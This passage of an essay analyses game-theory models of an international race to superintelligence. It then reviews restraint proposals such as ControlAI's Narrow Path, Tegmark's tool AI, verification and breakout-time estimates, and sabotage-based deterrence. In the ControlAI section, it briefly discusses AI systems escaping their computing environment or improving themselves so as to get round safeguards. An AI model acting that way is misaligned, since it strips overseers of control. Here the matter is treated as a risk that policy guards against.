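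The fourth world, Subversion, arises only between unequal rivals. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, but the rival should race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan to spend a healthy lead on safety, since a leader that slows down may tempt its rival to speed up.

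The paper's "moratorium" is also weaker than the word suggests, because the formulas assume that somebody always builds ASI. A state that pauses and wins builds it without risk, so two equal rivals that both pause each have a 50% chance of building it safely. The model therefore supports slow, careful development more directly than a lasting ban, and it makes restraint look better than it would if careful development were still dangerous.

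Tegmark's "suicide race" fits above the upper threshold, where C is so high that holding back requires no trust. Taken literally, it means everyone loses as soon as anyone finishes, so racing gains a state nothing when its rival races and ruins it when its rival would have held back. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a state pauses against a racing rival partly because it still has an 18% chance of building ASI first and safely. Tegmark doubts that anyone could build it safely in time, so in his argument restraint has to help instead by making it less likely that anyone finishes.

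### When fear of catastrophe is not enough

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND economists and mathematicians Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that caution achieves much less once a rival is racing. In their model, the first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, the added danger reduces both payoffs by c. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival has a probability x, below 50%, of coming first.

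The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, if coming first is worth 10 (A), coming second is worth 2 (B) and x is 20%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 2.4. When c is above 2.4, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as a trust dilemma. Despite the title of their paper, Abraham and colleagues therefore agree with Katzke and Futerman that joint restraint is stable if the danger is great enough.

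Abraham and colleagues disagree with Roussel and colleagues about what happens when trust fails. Their model assumes that one accelerating country imposes the whole cost c and that a second adds nothing to it. A country whose rival is accelerating should therefore accelerate too, however terrible the catastrophe would be. This assumption is reasonable if the first reckless project decides everyone's fate, but less so if two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave for future work.

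In a second version of their model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The more likely AGI is to arrive in the next round, the more the prize for coming first matters relative to the ordinary returns from safer AI, and the less each side can deter cheating by threatening to punish it later. Using a later set of RAND models, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

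The economist David Tan reaches a bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which considers two states that are ready to deploy AGI. Deployment costs an amount I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the state that deploys first gains V and the other gains nothing. If it goes wrong, both lose D. Deploying first is therefore worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so each state wants to deploy first once V is above I/π, no matter how large D is.

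If deployment costs 1, is safe 80% of the time and would otherwise cause a loss of 100, a state will deploy even when AGI is worth only 1.25, though it should expect to lose unless AGI is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and a worse catastrophe widens it.

Fear can even speed up the race. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%, it has an extra reason to go first, equal to a tenth of D. This is a mathematical version of Aschenbrenner's argument that the more careful side should be in front. The problem with that argument is that both sides can believe they are the more careful one.

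Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state waits. He says he is modelling a race already under way, whereas RAND's single-round game describes the choice to enter one. His argument is therefore more a reason to establish trust early than a proof that trust is impossible, and it is also a warning against holding back alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that domestic safety rules could reduce the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance if the follower kept racing.

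Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, defend the prisoner's dilemma on different grounds. They think governments care about relative power because defeat by a rival is a more immediate danger than misaligned AI. In their formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. If safety slows progress, each country improves its position by cutting safety, whatever the other does.

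This may describe how many governments think, but it assumes much of the conclusion, since the formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe. Under the formula, joint racing is bad for the racers only if ψ is above 1. If two countries both double their capability from 1 to 2 and ψ is 0.5, each country's security rises from 0.5 to 1. The harm comes from the risk of catastrophe that the formula omits, and a government that included this risk could be in a trust dilemma.

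### Whose interest counts

All these models treat a state as one person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real policy results from "nested games" inside each country. An American governing party, for example, faces a presidential election every four years and may prefer a quick success to the country's long-term interest.

Leaders may also value winning more than their citizens do, because they might welcome the domestic power that comes with an ASI, which citizens would see as a danger. In Katzke and Futerman's table, racing alone might be worth 2 to the public and 12 to its leader. With those payoffs, the public would be in a trust dilemma, but the leader would want to race even against a rival certain to hold back. Loss of control is a better deterrent for a selfish leader, who would suffer from it too, but only if the leader believes it could happen.

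The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Roussel and colleagues take growing concern among experts, the public and governments as a sign that states will increasingly see restraint as in their interest. However, their main examples of government action, such as President Biden's executive order on AI and the first international AI safety summits, date from 2023 and 2024, before the White House made "Winning the Race" its official aim.

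One unconcerned government is also enough to start a race. Suppose two equal rivals face the payoffs in Roussel and colleagues' model, but one puts the harm from a catastrophe at 1 and the other at 5. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would much rather that both paused, but once it knows its rival is racing, it does better to race as well.

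## What the critics propose instead of a race

A government in that position needs to know whether its rival is holding back and, if the rival isn't, needs a better response than racing. The critics' proposals range from banning superintelligence to developing it slowly under supervision.

### ControlAI's ban

ControlAI wrote *A Narrow Path* in 2024 because it had found no other comprehensive plan for preventing human extinction by AI. ControlAI shares Tegmark's view that the country that builds ASI first will lose along with everyone else. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and the plan's lead author, explained this view on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said that no company or country could solve the problem alone, and that even a company that learned to control its own ASI could not stop another from releasing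 a dangerous one.

The plan has three phases:

- Phase 0, "Safety", would prevent anyone from building ASI for at least 20 years. Countries would start at once, with new laws and regulators.
- Phase 1, "Stability", would create international bodies to keep these limits from collapsing under rivalry between states or because of rogue developers.
- Phase 2, "Flourishing", would develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and then use it to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

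Only Phase 0 has a stated length, which is 20 years. Miotti called this a "forcing function" because having a definite number made his team ask whether each measure would hold for that long. He also thought governments would need much of that time to build new institutions. Other AI development would continue, and he expected it to automate most labour even without superintelligence.

In a separate brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the group proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators. They could revoke licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal charges against developers who broke any of four prohibitions:

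- No superintelligent AI, meaning systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- No unbounded AI. Before building or deploying a system, a developer would need strong grounds for believing that it would not use dangerous capabilities. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would pass easily because it can do little else. The maker of a general chatbot might have to show that its training data contained no chemistry.
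- No breaking out. A system must not be able to escape the computing environment that its developers set up for it.
- No AI that improves other AI.

Miotti considers the last two essential, because an AI that could escape or improve itself could get round every other safeguard.

The ban on AI improving AI would also be the hardest to introduce. ControlAI tried to narrow it to "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing code by hand. But as one reader of the plan objected online, this covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. Miotti said in 2024 that he wanted to prevent GPT-4 from considerably helping to develop GPT-5. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering. The ban would now force companies to give up an ordinary working method.

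The regulator would also issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A data centre would need another if it could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. A business would need the third to build an application on a licensed model, and the regulator would grant it automatically if the application added no significant capabilities.

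Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so Miotti also wants governments to compare AI systems with people who work remotely. A model that outperformed them would exceed the limit however little computing power it had used. This puts the limit close to AGI, well below what most people would call superintelligence. He sets it there because he thinks such an AI could set off an intelligence explosion.

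Phase 1 would add two international bodies. An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor computing power and check that countries enforced the rules. A joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do research too risky for private companies and share its results with member countries once it had proved them safe.

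GUARD is meant to give countries a reason to join. The interviewer asked whether a country such as Nigeria could count on receiving the benefits, given that many discoveries would also help people make weapons. Miotti replied that GUARD might release some results only to member governments. Nigeria would still depend on the judgement of whoever ran the laboratory.

Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, proposes a simpler version without the 20-year period or the joint laboratory. The United States would ban superintelligence at home and then seek a treaty committing other countries to do the same. Members would police their own territory and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried to build it. The essay is also more urgent, because Miotti now thinks that better algorithms and chips could, within a few years,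 make an ASI project too small to monitor.

### Tegmark's tool AI

Tegmark ends *The Hopium Wars* by proposing tool AI as an alternative to the entente strategy. He defines it as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, medical research and today's military AI, since commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. Countries would go "full steam ahead" with every tool that met national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft.

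Companies would have to delay AGI, because nobody knows how to control it. Before selling it, a company would have to give a numerical guarantee of its safety. Tegmark would model this requirement on those for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001% per year. The rules would cover development as well as sale, as the rules for research that could start a pandemic do. Companies would then have a strong financial reason to work out how to control AGI.

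Tegmark and ControlAI both want to keep the benefits of controllable AI, and Tegmark expects international coordination to follow "along the lines of the Narrow Path plan". But ControlAI thinks national limits will collapse without an international system to support them, while Tegmark thinks countries will adopt standards out of self-interest and coordinate afterwards, with the United States and China jointly pressing everyone else to follow. His pause would also end as soon as someone met the standards, although he says AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

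The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. A strict drug regulator protects its own citizens even if other countries are careless, but a strict AGI regulator cannot, because an uncontrolled AGI built abroad could harm them too. A country that fears falling behind may refuse to adopt Tegmark's standards until it knows its rival has adopted them. His proposal therefore needs some form of verification earlier than he suggests.

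### Why a ban on ASI might be easier to check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. For AI, this could mean confirming the size of a training run, the results of safety tests or the amount of computing power in use.

Katzke and Futerman take their explanation of why verification is difficult from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is complying, but if they see too much, they learn things that make the country easier to attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that this problem is worst when inspectors cannot easily tell military from civilian uses, and when a technology is used throughout a country's armed forces and economy.

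Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on all AI would fail, because armies and businesses can use much the same models and because inspectors would have to look almost everywhere.

The critics are more hopeful about controlling ASI. Building it would take the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no part of the economy depends on it because it does not exist yet. Inspectors could visit without learning many secrets if governments kept their military AI at other sites. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and chips that report how people use them would provide further checks.

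This distinction between ordinary AI and ASI is less clear in the industry than it was on paper in 2024. The companies that sell ordinary AI are also trying to build ASI, and Miotti quotes Sam Altman calling OpenAI "before anything else … a superintelligence research company". The same training run in the same data centre might produce either next year's product or the banned system, and the developers might not know which until they had tested it. A workable treaty would therefore have to set its limit well below ASI. A lower limit would affect more ordinary businesses and make the treaty more like the kind that Katzke and Futerman think would fail.

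### Smaller and scattered projects

Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a ban harder to check. ControlAI would guard against both mainly by limiting data centres. The limits are supposed to ensure that a cheat would need years to finish a banned system after deciding to break the rules, a period nuclear inspectors call breakout time.

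Under the thresholds in ControlAI's brief, a data centre just small enough to avoid a licence performs 10^17 operations per second, roughly what 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. It would need 10^8 seconds, or about 38 months, to reach the 10^25 operations that require a training licence. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to train the same model to a tenth, the data centre could train it in less than four months.

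Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance each month of discovering any one secret site:

| Secret project | Time needed | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 38 months | 86% |
| Ten sites | 3.8 months | 86% |
| One site, training ten times cheaper | 3.8 months | 18% |
| Ten sites, training ten times cheaper | 0.4 months | 18% |

Using ten sites leaves other countries much less time to react, but it doesn't hide the project any better, because each site can reveal it. Miotti adds that scattered training is inefficient, since data moves more slowly between data centres than inside one. Cheaper training is the bigger threat, because it reduces both the time needed and the chance of discovery.

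Whether a government gains by cheating depends on the chance of discovery. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, joint restraint is worth 10 and a joint race is worth 1. Suppose a government values getting to ASI alone at 12, which tempts it to cheat, and expects its rival to start racing if the rival discovers the project in time. If the chance of discovery is q, cheating is worth 12(1 − q) + q, which is less than 10 once q is above about 18%. Even weak inspections can therefore deter a government that is only slightly tempted. If the government values getting there alone at 50, q has to be above 82%, and a tenfold improvement in algorithms would leave the inspectors' chance of discovery far below that.

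One answer is to lower the limits as algorithms improve. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes giving an international agency that power. Lowering the limits would restore the breakout time, but inspectors would have to monitor more and more ordinary computers. Limits on training also don't cover improvements that come from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that this "challenges" the system without invalidating it, so he also wants the comparison with remote workers.

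### Enforcement by treaty or by sabotage

Inspections help only if countries can act on the findings. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman think such measures would rarely be necessary, because leaders who understood how dangerous a race was would not want to restart one.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft agreement to postpone ASI through a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft gives more practical detail than Miotti's essay, including full treaty text, ways to find and monitor existing AI chips, and stages that build up gradually from today's situation. The search for chips addresses a problem with any late agreement, which is that a government could sign it while keeping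 a hidden stockpile.

Another proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction, relies on threats instead of a treaty. Each major power would be ready to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce a decisive advantage, by hacking it or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres. Because every power would expect this, none would seriously attempt to gain such an advantage. Supporters also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to continue competing in economic and military uses of the technology. They do not believe that voluntary pauses can stop governments from seeking military dominance through AI.

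Using the threat of sabotage to restrain rivals doesn't require them to trust each other, but the critics worry that it relies on the same attacks that make a race so dangerous. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until it has been attacked, but a saboteur has to guess how far the rival project has got and act before it succeeds. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. They also warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems.

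Katzke and Futerman expect fear of conflict to help enforce a treaty too. But a treaty would at least give both sides an agreed limit and some shared evidence about who had crossed it, which should make an attack based on a misunderstanding less likely.

### A slower road to superintelligence

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", published a plan to delay superintelligence without banning it for good. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the six authors want to slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Thomas Larsen, one of the six, said development should take "many years, maybe a decade or so".

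"AI 2040: Plan A" presents its plan as a story. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after researchers have spent a decade working on alignment while governments kept the process reversible. Life still changes extremely fast, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

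Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the scenario assumes that America makes only good choices while other countries behave naturally, including trying to thwart America when that suits them. The scenario is therefore a standard for judging other policies rather than a forecast of what Washington is likely to do. But Plan A may be easier for governments to accept than ControlAI's proposal. A government that believes ASI would bring enormous benefits could agree to reach it in 2040, while a ban with no end date would require it to give up those benefits altogether.

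Governments were still far from either agreement. Washington and Beijing were considering official talks in the spring of 2026, but these would have been only a beginning. In June, Miotti saw "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation", though he found support elsewhere. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, had both called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers wanted binding limits.

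Miotti also describes how the US government reacted to Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at cyberattacks that the company withheld it from wide release in April. The White House set up voluntary reviews of new models before release. It later used export controls to bar foreigners from using Mythos and a weaker version called Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to disable both. The government evidently can stop a model quickly, but it used that power to keep American technology from foreigners, which is closer to racing than to restraint.

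### Cheats, outsiders and enforcers

The most common objection to a treaty is that somebody would break it. Miotti replies that countries have controlled dangerous technologies before, through the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and bans on human cloning. This record is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which has no inspectors, and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear bombs. The world survived both failures, but it might not survive a single successful violation of an ASI ban. A better reply is that a country that broke the ban would endanger itself too, though this deters only a government that believes in the danger.

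China presents particular difficulties for ControlAI's version. Its regulators are not independent of the Communist Party, and local officials often protect the companies that bring them growth. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A treaty could instead rely on inspections by the central government and an international body, a role the IAEA already plays in China's civil nuclear industry. China's incentive to comply may also weaken once it can make enough good chips itself and no longer needs foreign ones.

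A related objection is that a treaty would bind only cautious countries, leaving reckless ones free to go ahead. Miotti answers that the reckless ones would struggle to get the equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. Cutting off supplies could stop most countries. It would be much less reliable against China, so China has to join the agreement, and it would not stop terrorists if ASI became cheap to build. Rendall and colleagues advise the United States to pursue safety both on its own and with other countries, so their proposal does not depend entirely on China signing a treaty.

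Some people fear those who would enforce limits on AI more than those who would break them. The interviewer suggested to Miotti that an institution that controls what everyone on earth may build would be authoritarian. He answered that governments already forbid people to build nuclear weapons in their backyards, and few consider this tyranny. He also argued that waiting would lead to more surveillance, because a few large data centres are easy to watch, but if anyone could build dangerous AI at home, governments would have to watch everybody.

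This defends inspections well, but GUARD less well, because GUARD could have the most powerful AI in the world. Whoever controlled the laboratory might dominate its member countries, much as the head of a national ASI project could dominate a single country. The futurist David Wood, on his blog dw2, prefers a pause for everyone to a single authorised developer, partly because even a careful laboratory could lose control of an ASI. He thinks a pause could last, since AI designed for narrow tasks could help inspectors keep up with cheats. The AI Futures Project would instead spread power among more companies and countries. That would make it less likely that one of them dominates, but it would give inspectors more projects to watch and more governments to worry about.
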